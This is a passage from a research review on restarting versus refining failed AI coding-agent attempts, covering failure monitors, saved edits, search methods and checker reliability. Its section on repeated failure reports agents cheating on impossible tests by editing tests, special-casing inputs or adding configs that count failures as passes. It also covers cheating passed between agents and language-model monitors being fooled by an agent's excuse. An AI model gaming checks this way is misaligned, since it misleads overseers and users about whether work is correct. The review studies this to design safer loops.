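Shen and colleagues showed that some attempts are worth abandoning, but they used values measured after the run was over. Srinivasan and colleagues showed that easily computed signals at 20,000 tokens don't identify such attempts. In their main setting, the typical run ended somewhere between 40,000 and 60,000 tokens. If their agents went wrong as early as those of Shen and colleagues, at 28 percent of the run, the decisive step would come between about 11,000 and 17,000 tokens. The mistake would often come before the check at 20,000 tokens, but it might be a misreading that had not yet caused any visible error.

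Waiting for clearer evidence uses up the budget for a fresh attempt. Shen and colleagues calculated that if every failed run were restarted at step 50, the fresh attempts would have only a 2 percent chance of success. Measuring V during a run is also impractical, because even eight continuations from a single step are eight more attempts at the task, and an agent with a reliable checker could submit whichever one succeeded.

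The studies also cover different tasks. Even perfect knowledge of V would help only on tasks that an agent solves some of the time. A gain of 0.13 on 21 of 150 tasks averages to less than 2 points over the whole set, though the 24 tasks with one or seven successes in eight could add a little. A restart could therefore have been right for a small group of attempts without this showing in Srinivasan and colleagues' average over all tasks.

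A long run may also have succeeded already. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, tested coding agents' patches after every step. In successful runs by two open models, a median of 35 to 60 percent of the steps came after the first correct patch, and the agents spent most of those steps checking. Treating length as a sign of failure would therefore discard finished work. In 1 to 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct patch, later edits broke it and the run ended unsolved. The records count these runs as failures, but the agent needed to stop at the correct patch or return to it rather than start again.

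Monitors may do better with evidence that these tests left out. Wang, Lyu and colleagues' live system learns from test progress during the run. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, but it restarts with saved edits, and a late alarm is more useful if the new attempt doesn't have to repeat all the work of the old one.

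## Live trials: what a new attempt should keep from the old one

Replayed records can't show whether a new attempt benefits from an old one's work, so testing this requires a live trial. In the trial by Wang, Lyu and colleagues, a monitor stopped coding agents that seemed likely to fail, and the replacement attempts could use the stopped agents' code edits.

### Stopping a run and saving its edits

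The monitor is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the agents it watches. From step 20 on, it estimates the chance of failure from the task description and the agent's last eight steps. Wang and colleagues trained it on 11 runs of each of 350 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A run's final result is weak evidence about any particular step, so they added two more training signals. First, they replayed each run's commands, tested the code after each edit, and trained the monitor to predict the share of initially failing tests that passed at that point. Second, they paired successful and failed runs of the same task at similar points and trained the monitor to score the successful run higher.

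The false-alarm budget is the share of runs on course to succeed that the monitor may stop by mistake. For agents using Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor caught 30.5 percent of failing runs with a budget of 5 percent, and ending those runs without a replacement saved 20.4 percent of all tokens. With a budget of 25 percent, it caught 68.3 percent.

For the restart trial, Wang and colleagues used budgets of 10 and 25 percent, because 5 percent stopped too few runs. After an alarm, the old run continued until it had made another edit and then gone five steps without editing. The same model then started again with a fresh context and the original files. It could use a command to view, apply or remove the old run's saved edits. The researchers told it that these edits might be correct, incomplete or wrong, and that it should reproduce the bug before trying them.

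The table shows results from five runs on each of 100 test tasks, with a 25 percent false-alarm budget. The figures in brackets are extra tokens relative to a single ordinary attempt.

| Model | No restarts | Cold restart | Restart with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% (+12.1%) | 52.0% (+39.2%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% (+18.2%) | 71.8% (+43.8%) |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.6% (+9.8%) | 65.2% (+36.9%) |

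Restarting with edits beat leaving the agents alone by a statistically significant margin for all three models. Its advantage over cold restarts was significant for Qwen3.6-27B and for the three models pooled, but not for either of the other two models individually.

Every new attempt had a fresh limit of 100 steps, however many the old one had used. The trial therefore doesn't show that restarting beats continuing within a shared budget, and restarting didn't do so in Srinivasan and colleagues' replays. If other tasks are waiting, the extra tokens are also better used on those. For every 100 tasks, restarting Qwen3.6-27B with edits solved about 5 more tasks and used as many tokens as 44 ordinary attempts. With those tokens, the model would have solved about 29 new tasks of the same difficulty.

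### Where the gain comes from

The published rates also give the success rate among only the stopped runs. Wang and colleagues knew what would have happened without an alarm because they had run every attempt to the end.

| Model | Runs stopped, of 500 | Success if continued | Success after a cold restart | Success after a restart with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 239 | 25% | 28% | 33% |
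| Qwen3.6-27B | 194 | 41% | 42% | 55% |
| Gemma4-31B | 203 | 38% | 41% | 45% |

The middle two columns show the averages of the continuation value V and the restart value R, except that R here includes a fresh budget. Fresh attempts did only slightly better than the attempts they replaced. R would be well above V if the monitor had mostly caught bad attempts at solvable tasks, so it seems mainly to have detected hard tasks, as the monitors tested on recorded runs did, even though its training included pairs of runs at the same task.

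The saved edits helped most with false alarms, where the monitor stopped a run that would have succeeded. Of the 194 Qwen3.6-27B runs that the monitor stopped, 80 were false alarms. Cold restarts lost 22 of these, while restarts with edits lost only 7. Of the 114 runs that would have failed, cold restarts rescued 23 and restarts with edits rescued 33. In total, restarts with edits produced 25 more successes than cold restarts, and 15 of those came from false alarms.

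Some of those runs had probably already produced a good patch, since Cim and colleagues found that successful agents often keep working long after their first correct patch. Restarts also lost fewer runs when Wang and colleagues let the old run finish its edits (7 of the 80) than when they saved the edits at the moment of the alarm (15 of the 80).

### Why edits may mislead less than a summary

Wang and colleagues chose to keep edits rather than a written summary because, they report, long summaries anchored the new attempt to the old one's faulty reasoning. They give no results for restarts with summaries, so their trial doesn't test this explanation.

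*LongPuzzleBench* (2026), a test of agents that solve visual puzzles through a screen interface, provides some evidence about what a new attempt should keep. In one condition, agents wrote a structured account of the failure before trying again. In all 24 accounts, the agents blamed problems with carrying out or observing moves, such as a missing screenshot. None identified the usual cause, which was that the agent had filled all the free holes it needed for moving pieces. In 15 accounts, the agent said to continue or retest the failed plan, and in none did it propose a different one. Some histories ended before the final dead end, so the agents had not always seen it.

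A summary of a failed attempt can pass on a wrong diagnosis, and the next attempt may have no easy way to check it. An agent can check a patch by applying it, running the tests and removing it if they still fail. The patch also leaves out the reasoning that produced it.

However, code can also anchor a model. Verma's small models often repeated a failed program that they could see. Wang and colleagues' agents were larger, started with the original files and were told to reproduce the bug first. Many of the saved patches were also on the way to success, whereas every program in Verma's experiment had already failed.

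### Comparing what to carry over

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of written records. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini 75 real bugs from Python projects and allowed it up to eight responses per attempt. For each of 181 failed attempts, they ran five new ones, each starting from the original files, and varied only the text added to the prompt. The last column counts a fix only if it also passed the other tests that the project's own fix passes.

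| Text added to the prompt | Bug fixed | Fixed, with other tests passing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 28.2% |
| Shortened transcript | 39.2% | 33.1% |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% | 35.6% |
| Failing tests, errors and names of edited files | 35.4% | 30.4% |
| The lesson and the test information | 39.8% | 30.9% |

All four kinds of text did better than no text, but none of the differences was significant. The transcript's effect also changed during the study, from an apparent gain of 18.6 points on the first 46 tasks to a loss of 5.9 on the remaining 29. Most of the variation came from the failures themselves, since 63 were not fixed under any condition and 17 were fixed under all five.

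The transcript seemed to help, which is surprising after Verma's results. One likely reason is that 81 of the 181 failed attempts hadn't changed any source file, so their transcripts contained no wrong patch to copy. They still recorded what the agent had read, which is valuable when an attempt has only eight responses. Of the new attempts that received nothing from the old one, 31 percent again ended without changing a source file, compared with 14 percent of those that received the transcript.

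In a follow-up, telling the agent only that an earlier attempt had failed made no significant difference. GPT-5.4 mini fixed 12.2 percentage points more failures when given the transcript than when told only of the failure, a significant difference. For the larger GPT-5.4, the difference was 16.5 points but not significant.

Ye and colleagues suggest that seeing the output of failed tests encourages agents to write patches aimed only at those tests. Of the 71 fixes made with the transcript, 11 failed other tests, compared with 3 of 54 with nothing added and 3 of 67 with the lesson. The explanation remains a hypothesis because they made this check after seeing the main results, and many of the failures concerned code formatting or timing.

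A list of failed approaches is shorter than a transcript and can come from someone other than the agent that failed. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, Hanchun Wang (2026) had a separate agent record what an attempt had tried, how it had failed and what to do instead. The next agent had to accept or reject each record and give a reason. On scientific programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 31.6 percent on a plain retry and 36.8 percent with one record. With a record of three failed rounds it passed 47.4 percent, compared with 44.7 percent when it saw the code and output of those rounds directly. The percentages fit a set of 38 tasks, so one record would have gained two tasks over a plain retry, and the three-round record one task over the direct code and output. The study had no control with three plain retries, so the two three-round scores may partly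 reflect the extra attempts.

Advice can also help when it isn't based on a failure. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested models that write programs to control robots. Giving them fixed guidance and longer instructions from the start reduced first-attempt failures from 565 to 442 in 700 scenes. The models' final success rate was at least as high as when they got guidance only after a failure. A trial of failure notes therefore needs a control in which the first attempt gets equally good general instructions.

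The evidence so far is strongest for keeping saved edits, which led to significantly better results than a cold restart, in the statistical sense, on long repository tasks. No trial has compared saved edits directly with a transcript or a list of failed approaches. Written notes may be most useful when they include test results. In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' experiment on Terminal-Bench, summaries helped when they contained test results, but independent attempts did better when the summaries lacked them.

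### Letting a controller decide

The systems described so far restart after an alarm or a failed attempt and always carry over the same kind of material. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal and colleagues at Meta gave both decisions to a controller, a set of language-model calls that directs other agents, called workers. The controller repeats four stages:

1. It updates a short account of what the workers have achieved.
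2. It proposes possible next pieces of work, without being told the remaining budget.
3. It weighs the proposals against that budget and picks one.
4. It writes the instructions and selects which earlier outputs each worker will see.

A worker given no earlier output makes a cold restart, while one given a failed proof and a criticism of it can repair the proof. The controller can therefore use different kinds of retry on the same problem, or stop and submit any earlier result.

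Dahal and colleagues compared the four-stage controller with a simpler one that had the same workers and call limit but made each decision in a single call, with the whole history in its context. The four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark at the largest budgets. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour, GPT-5.5 scored 71.5 percent with the four-stage controller and 63.7 percent with the simpler one. The simpler controller used only about 18 percent of its 1,200 calls there, so much of the gain may come from working longer. With Opus 4.8 and a limit of 400 calls, the four-stage controller scored lower, at 56.6 percent against 62.7.

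The gains don't seem to come from more restarting. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on proof problems, the four-stage controller produced about twice as many worker outputs as the simpler one, but roughly ten times as many links from earlier outputs to later ones. Its verdicts also ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 88 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the confidence ratings of the workers that wrote the proofs.

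A separate controller doesn't always help. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested controllers that stepped in every ten steps and whenever an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated itself or failed twice in a row. The controllers raised the cost without improving the success rate.

### Changing the plan without restarting

An agent may also be able to drop a bad plan while keeping its context and its progress in the environment. *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2025) presents a system for this, also called DPR. A model scores the agent's progress from 0 to 10 after every step, and every three steps the system makes small changes to the agent's instructions. When five scores in a row fall below 4, another model call diagnoses the problem and writes a new plan, which the agent follows for five steps. In one household task, an agent kept trying to heat a tomato on the stove until the system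 gave it a new plan to use the microwave.

On the same 134 household tasks that Shinn and colleagues used, GPT-5 solved 46 percent without ReflexGrad, 53 percent with only its diagnoses, 69 percent with only its small changes, and 88 percent with both. The full system used about 75 calls per task, roughly enough for five ordinary attempts, but Kadu and Krishnan didn't test five cold restarts. With the smaller Qwen-3-8B, another method, ReflAct, solved 81 percent using about 10 calls per task, while ReflexGrad solved 75 percent using about 100. ReflAct's prompt included one worked example, which suggests that some failures came from missing information about the environment.

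### Extending or restarting as a bandit problem

Search methods treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between the slot machine that has paid best and others that might pay better. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to failed programs. Its method, REx, treats each program as a machine and each repair as a play. Every repair creates a new program, and so adds a machine. REx can repair the program that passes the most tests or one that it has tried less often. Arimbur notes that it can also sample a new program instead.

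Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, made the choice between a new answer and further refinement at every point in a growing tree of answers. Their method, AB-MCTS, needs a score between 0 and 1 for each answer, such as the share of tests passed. One version works as follows:

1. Keep separate records of the scores r from fresh answers and from refinements. For each record, calculate α = 0.5 + Σr and β = 0.5 + Σ(1 − r).
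2. Draw a random number from the Beta distribution with each pair of values. This distribution lies between 0 and 1, has a mean of α/(α + β), and narrows as scores accumulate.
3. If the number for fresh answers is higher, ask the model for a new answer to the original task.
4. If the number for refinements is higher, pick an existing answer by similar random draws. Then use the same procedure to decide whether to write a new refinement of it or to work on one of its earlier refinements.
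5. Score the result, add the score to the relevant records, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose three fresh answers scored 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and two refinements of the best one scored 0.7 and 0.8. For fresh answers, α and β are both 2. For refinements, α is 2 and β is 1. The resulting means are 0.50 for fresh answers and 0.67 for refinements, and the method generates a fresh answer with probability 0.30. If the next two refinements score only 0.25 each, both means become 0.50 and that probability rises to 0.50. The method moves towards restarting as refinements score worse, without a monitor or a fixed cutoff.

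The rule estimates the score of the next answer rather than comparing V with R. It ignores the remaining budget and the difference in how many tokens the two options use. It may also select many useless refinements of a program that passes 90 percent of the tests with the wrong algorithm. Later methods address some of these problems. According to *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026), BG-MCTS accounts for the remaining budget, while the paper's own method, CodeTriage, also uses the content of a proposed repair to decide whether to pursue it.

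Misaki and colleagues tested AB-MCTS on programming contests with up to 128 calls to GPT-4o or 512 to DeepSeek-V3. At the largest budgets, it solved more problems than sampling independent answers or running a standard tree search. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed similarly up to about 64 calls. The results show that refining some answers is better than always starting afresh, but the study did not test refinement alone, so it is unclear how much the fresh starts contributed.

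Without test results, models seem to choose poorly between refining a program and changing its method. In *SELF-REDRAFT* (2025), they had to make this choice from their own criticism, and most models gave little useful guidance on when to change. Even with up to 17 programs, they solved a smaller share of problems than eight independent samples did. That comparison favours the independent samples because it counts a problem as solved if any of the eight is correct, which assumes perfect selection.

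### Restarting or keeping the work

These results support keeping earlier work more strongly than they support restarting. Cold restarts barely improved Qwen3.6-27B's results, even with a fresh budget, while access to the old edits added 5 points. The four-stage controller's gains came with heavy reuse of earlier outputs, and ReflexGrad improved on its baseline without restarting.

The fresh context may help as well, but its effect is harder to isolate. Wang and colleagues didn't run the natural control, which would be to give the stopped agents another 100 steps in their old context. In Hasan and colleagues' experiment with correct hints, moving to a new session doubled Muse's success rate but made almost no difference to the other three models. Vendors' advice to clear a cluttered context may therefore help some models more than others.

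A saved patch might be wrong, so it is more like the variable values that many satisfiability solvers keep when they restart than like the clauses they learn, which are certain. An agent's nearest equivalent to a learned clause is a reproducible test result, such as a particular patch failing a particular test. That result still holds in the next attempt, but it rules out only one patch, whereas a clause can rule out a vast number of combinations. To rule out a whole approach, the agent has to explain why the patch failed, and the puzzle agents' accounts show how easily such an explanation can be wrong.

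## Reliability: when the checker is wrong or missing

Restart theory assumes that a program can recognise success without error. A proof checker comes close to this, but a test suite may not cover the fault, and a language model acting as judge may accept a wrong answer. A loop that stops at the first accepted answer will return it even if it is wrong. Fresh attempts can produce wrong answers that pass a weak checker by chance, and refinement adds a further risk because the agent can learn from the feedback how to pass without being correct.

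### Why more attempts bring more wrong answers

Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and f the false-acceptance rate, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer. If the checker accepts every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)·f).

If a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f = 0.02 of wrong ones, 98 percent of accepted answers are right on a task where each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5, but only 20 percent are right where p = 0.005. On the harder task, 50 attempts produce an accepted answer about 72 percent of the time. The accepted answer is right in 14 percent of all runs and wrong in 57 percent.

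Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for a checker that also rejects some right answers. Let a be the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and s the chance that the checker accepts it at all. The chance that N attempts end in a right answer is then

(a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N).

Extra attempts bring the chance of a right answer closer to a/s but never above it. On the harder task, no budget can raise it above 20 percent.

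On any one task, an accepted answer is as likely to be right on the fiftieth attempt as on the first. Across a mix of easy and hard tasks, later acceptances are less reliable because mostly hard tasks remain. Suppose p is 0.5 on 50 tasks and 0.005 on another 50, with f still at 0.02.

| Attempts allowed per task | Right answers | Wrong answers accepted | Tasks with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1.5 | 73 |
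| 5 | 49 | 6 | 45 |
| 50 | 56 | 30 | 14 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 50 adds about 7 right answers and 24 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop working on a task after six rejections. By then the task is almost certainly hard, and the next accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

### What researchers have measured

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in generated programs. The study used the original HumanEval tests as the checker and a much longer set of tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. When the penalty for a faulty program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for computation.

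They also built a two-level model of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, Llama solves the easy tasks, 58 percent of the total, with probability 0.87 and the hard ones with probability 0.13, and the tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs. An accepted program would then be right 96 percent of the time on an easy task and 37 percent of the time on a hard one. Much of the problem came from tasks with poor tests, so the false-acceptance rate f varies between tasks, as does the success probability p.

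*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in mathematics. It grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before a checker accepted one. Experts then examined a sample of the accepted solutions and rejected 28 percent where the model had needed two attempts, 35 percent where it had needed three or four, and 49 percent where it had needed five to eight. Some of the rejected solutions may have reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. A language model judging the same solutions rejected about half as many as the experts did.

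A better model doesn't remove the need for a better checker. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B but 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs were more reliable when they came from stronger models. Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs, but the wrong ones tend to look more like correct ones. If the 31 percent rate also held on a task that GPT-4o solves 5 percent of the time, only about 15 percent of its accepted programs would be right. Anyone who changes the model therefore needs to measure f again.

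### Whether repeated failure leads to cheating

Refining is also risky because the agent learns something about the check from each failure. An agent that can't do the task may use what it learns to pass anyway, for example by editing the test or by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat to pass tests. They altered the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written task, for instance by requiring one call to return two different values, so agents could pass only by cheating. They told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any flaw they found. On 349 software tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time.

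Allowing several submissions, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent and the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80 to 83 percent. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra chances. If an agent had an independent 5 percent chance of cheating in each attempt, ten cold restarts would produce at least one cheat 40 percent of the time, even without feedback. No honest attempt can pass an impossible task, so a loop that restarts until something passes can only return a cheat.

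Longer runs also give an agent more chances to cheat. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between coding agents' measured scores and their real performance widened as their step budgets grew. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the cheating, since Zhong and colleagues found more of it on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, perhaps because an agent has to understand the code to cheat.

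*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of failure. The researchers had three models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no cheating in any of them. They used the difference between the models' average internal activations for the two kinds of story to measure how badly a task is going. They then told the models that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time. The measure rose with N up to about ten failures, but it did not rise with the number of seconds the tests had taken, which was given in the same message.

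When Qwen3.6-27B attempted ImpossibleBench tasks, the measure rose over the ten turns before the model cheated and barely changed in runs where it did not cheat. When the researchers altered the model's activations to lower the measure, cheating on one task fell from 97 to 39 percent. Raising the measure increased cheating on another task from 41 to 87 percent. In both cases the model still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but the intervention changed how long it kept trying honest fixes.

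This is good evidence that failure can contribute to cheating in Qwen, but the effect in ordinary runs is probably much smaller. The measure's natural rise before a cheat was only about a tenth of the change the researchers imposed to increase cheating. Of the runs without cheating, 73 percent also reached the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, the measure was about as high in honest failures as in cheating runs.

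Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes related representations in Claude. According to the news site The Decoder, a signal for desperation rose as Claude failed at an impossible coding task, and strengthening it made Claude cheat more.

Once an agent has found a way to cheat, keeping its context makes it likely to cheat again. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played ten games of Wordle in a row. The environment contained a hidden way to find the solution, and the models' memory carried over between games. They often needed several games to discover the trick, but after using it once they almost always used it again. A cold restart would remove that knowledge, though the new attempt could rediscover the trick.

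A warm restart, which carries code into the new attempt, may also carry over a way of cheating the tests. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten test-passing programs written by an agent that had learned to cheat in training. That agent usually cheated by adding a configuration file that made failing tests count as passes. After receiving the programs, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 percent of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. The ten programs came from other tasks or earlier interactions, so the agents were not restarting a failed attempt, but the result shows that passing a test is not enough reason to carry code into a new attempt.

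### Repair without a failing test

An agent with no checker has to decide for itself whether its work needs repair. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) asked two small models to find and fix bugs in C++ programs, up to 100 times in a row. The programs were 40 submissions to each of 20 contest problems, some correct and some faulty. The models saw only the current program, without test results or earlier changes. They either rewrote the whole file or made one edit at a time.

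The table shows the results of one round of repair at temperature 0. The repair rate is the share of runs starting with a faulty program that fixed it, and the damage rate is the share of runs starting with a correct program that broke it.

| Model and kind of repair | Faulty programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, single edit | 2.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 10.1% | 16.5% |
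| Qwen2.5-7B, single edit | 0.4% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 1.9% | 9.9% |

If a round of repair fixes a fraction α of the incorrect programs and breaks a fraction β of the correct ones, it increases the number of correct programs only when the share already correct is below α/(α + β). For Gemini, that threshold is 38 percent with whole-file repair and 7 percent with single edits.

Many runs ended in a cycle. In one, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a length calculation, then put it back in the next round. Both times, its written explanation contradicted the edit. Cycles were more common with single edits. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to write a given program correctly in only one way. If so, it can switch to that version when it rewrites the whole file, but a single edit has to fit into code written differently.

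These were small models working without a stated goal, so the rates are weak evidence of how a frontier agent with a task description and a test suite would behave. A record of past changes might also have prevented some of the cycles. But Cim and colleagues found that coding agents sometimes damage finished work too.

A detector that flags likely errors reduces needless repair, but it has to be very precise. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a model retried reasoning questions that a detector had flagged, using a diagnosis of the supposed error. Retries corrected only about 12 percent of the wrong answers, and the paper's figures imply that they also made about 75 percent of the flagged right answers wrong. Retrying therefore raised accuracy only if at least 86 percent of the flagged answers were wrong. The actual share was 88 percent, for a net gain of about 8 questions in 540.

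### Stricter and more independent checkers

For restarts, the most useful improvement to a checker is a lower false-acceptance rate, even if it then rejects more right answers. If the checker rejects a right answer, the agent can try again and find another, but once it accepts a wrong answer, the agent stops. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes the same argument for choosing among many samples.

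On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that how strict a checker should be depends on the number of attempts. With a single attempt, discarding patches that a language-model checker scored below 0.5 lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because some discarded patches were correct and there was no other attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

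Requiring several checks to agree is one way to be stricter. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) accepts a proof only if all k separate checks accept it, but also rejects more valid proofs as a result. On the hard task with p = 0.005, adding a second checker with f = 0.02 and errors independent of the first's would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 20 to 93 percent. If the second checker accepted half of the wrong answers that the first one accepts, the share would rise only to 33 percent.

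Different checkers often make the same mistakes. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote over nine judge calls was no better than a single call on these problems, although it was as much as 4.8 points better on a set of science questions.

Tests written by a model can share the solution's misunderstanding of the task. In *Verification Trap* (2026), going from 5 to 30 such tests barely reduced how often the selection missed a correct program. A test from a different source, such as the user's own example, would help more than another 25 from the model.

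### Hidden tests and the option to stop

Hidden tests suit refinement because an agent can't tailor its code to a test it never sees. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered honest performance because agents lost useful feedback. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but they could still write code that treated the test inputs as special cases. A sensible compromise is to let the agent refine against some tests and keep others hidden for the final decision. But if the agent learns the results of the hidden tests and keeps refining, those tests gradually become another source of feedback.

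Hidden tests help restarts only if they rarely accept wrong solutions. Reviewing the code can catch some cheats that tests miss, but it isn't reliable enough on its own. Language-model monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cheats on ImpossibleBench's short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on its software tasks. One monitor accepted an agent's explanation that its cheat preserved compatibility with older code. Hu and colleagues found that review reduced the number of cheats agents delivered, but reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

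A limit on attempts is the simplest protection for restarts, and it need not reduce the number of tasks solved. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) considers how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many tasks. If the attempts are assigned in advance and each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, attempt number k + 1 adds p·(1 − p)^k to the expected number of solved tasks, because it matters only if the first k fail. This is largest when p is 1/(k + 1), so both hopeless and nearly certain tasks should get few attempts. On the hardest set of problems, a policy that used a related model's past results to choose tasks raised the share solved from 14 to 27 percent. Without such information, no policy Bae tested did better than trying each unsolved task in turn.

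Bae's gains almost vanished when the checker accepted 5 percent of wrong answers, but rejecting 20 percent of right answers did little harm. At that 5 percent rate and an average of 16 attempts per problem, most of the hopeless problems ended with an accepted wrong answer. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) notes that false acceptances can even increase the number of problems solved by a method that otherwise keeps working on hard ones. Accepting a wrong answer ends a hopeless search and frees its budget for other problems. An attempt limit frees the same budget without delivering a wrong answer.

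A limit alone is less effective for refinement, because an agent can cheat before reaching it. The agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. Zhong and colleagues let agents end an attempt by asking for human help when they found an error in the task. On the contradictory software tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a fairly small loss on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so the option helps only if the model is inclined to use it. People can also impose limits that apply whatever the agent decides.

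## Deployed loops: limits, records and undoing side effects

Developers who restart an agent in ordinary work can't measure V and R first, so they follow rules of thumb, mostly from the companies that make the tools, some of which conflict. Outside a benchmark, a restart also can't reset everything, because the failed attempt may already have sent a message or moved money.

### How developers restart agents

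In its guide, Anthropic tells Claude Code users to clear the context after two failed corrections of the same problem and write a better prompt that includes what they have learned. It claims that a clean session with a better prompt almost always beats a long session full of corrections. The makers of Cursor, another coding tool, similarly advise users whose agent builds the wrong thing to revert the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again.

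Neither company gives data for this advice. Both change the instructions along with the context, so the better prompt might have worked just as well in the old session.

OpenAI's guide to Codex instead recommends staying in one thread while the work concerns the same problem, because this "preserves the reasoning trail". If Codex makes the same mistake twice, the guide advises asking it for a retrospective and adding the lesson to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that Codex loads automatically. Duke University's teaching page *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* suggests a fresh start when the agent keeps referring to an old assumption. The sources agree on separating unrelated tasks but disagree about what to do after repeated failure on one task. Experiments haven't settled this question for current models. In Hasan and colleagues' test, a new session clearly helped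 only one of four models.

Some long-running agents restart even when nothing has failed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled, and that compaction didn't fix this. Its engineers therefore cleared the context at intervals and started a new agent with a handover note on the state of the work and the next steps. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, the handover files in a November 2025 version included a list marking each feature as passing or failing its tests, a progress file, a Git repository (which stores every saved version of the code) and a start-up script. The engineers wrote the feature list in JSON, a structured data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it than plain text notes.

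These resets added tokens, delay and complexity. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, and Anthropic dropped the resets. Cursor's developers, who run hundreds of agents on one codebase for weeks, wrote in a post on scaling agents that they still needed periodic fresh starts against "drift and tunnel vision". Such advice goes out of date quickly. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

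### The Ralph loop

The best-known restart script is the Ralph loop, named after a character in *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form, it is one line of shell script that gives Claude Code the same prompt file again whenever a session ends. VentureBeat's *How Ralph Wiggum went from 'The Simpsons' to the biggest name* dates the loop to about May 2025. Its inventor, Geoffrey Huntley, describes it in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*.

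Each pass starts with an empty context and works on one item. Huntley prompts the agent to read the specifications and a plan file, choose the most important item, search the code to see whether it already exists, write it and run the relevant tests. The next pass inherits the code, the plan and AGENT.md, where the agent records how to build and run the project. Huntley also has the agent explain in each test why the test matters, because later passes won't have that reasoning in their context. These are warm restarts, and many of them follow a finished item rather than a failure.

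Because the agent starts with a fresh context, it sometimes misses an existing feature when searching the code and writes it a second time. Huntley often throws out the plan file and has the agent write a new one by comparing the code with the specifications. Even with fresh contexts, a person still has to choose between restarting and refining the code. On some mornings the code doesn't compile, and Huntley must decide whether to return to an earlier version or write prompts to rescue the current one.

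Not every loop called Ralph restarts. According to a developer's blog post, *I mostly stopped using Ralph* (2026), the official Ralph plugin for Claude Code resends the prompt within the same session, so failed attempts stay in the context. Claude Code's newer /goal command also stays in one session. After each turn, a separate model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's condition is met. If it isn't, the agent continues.

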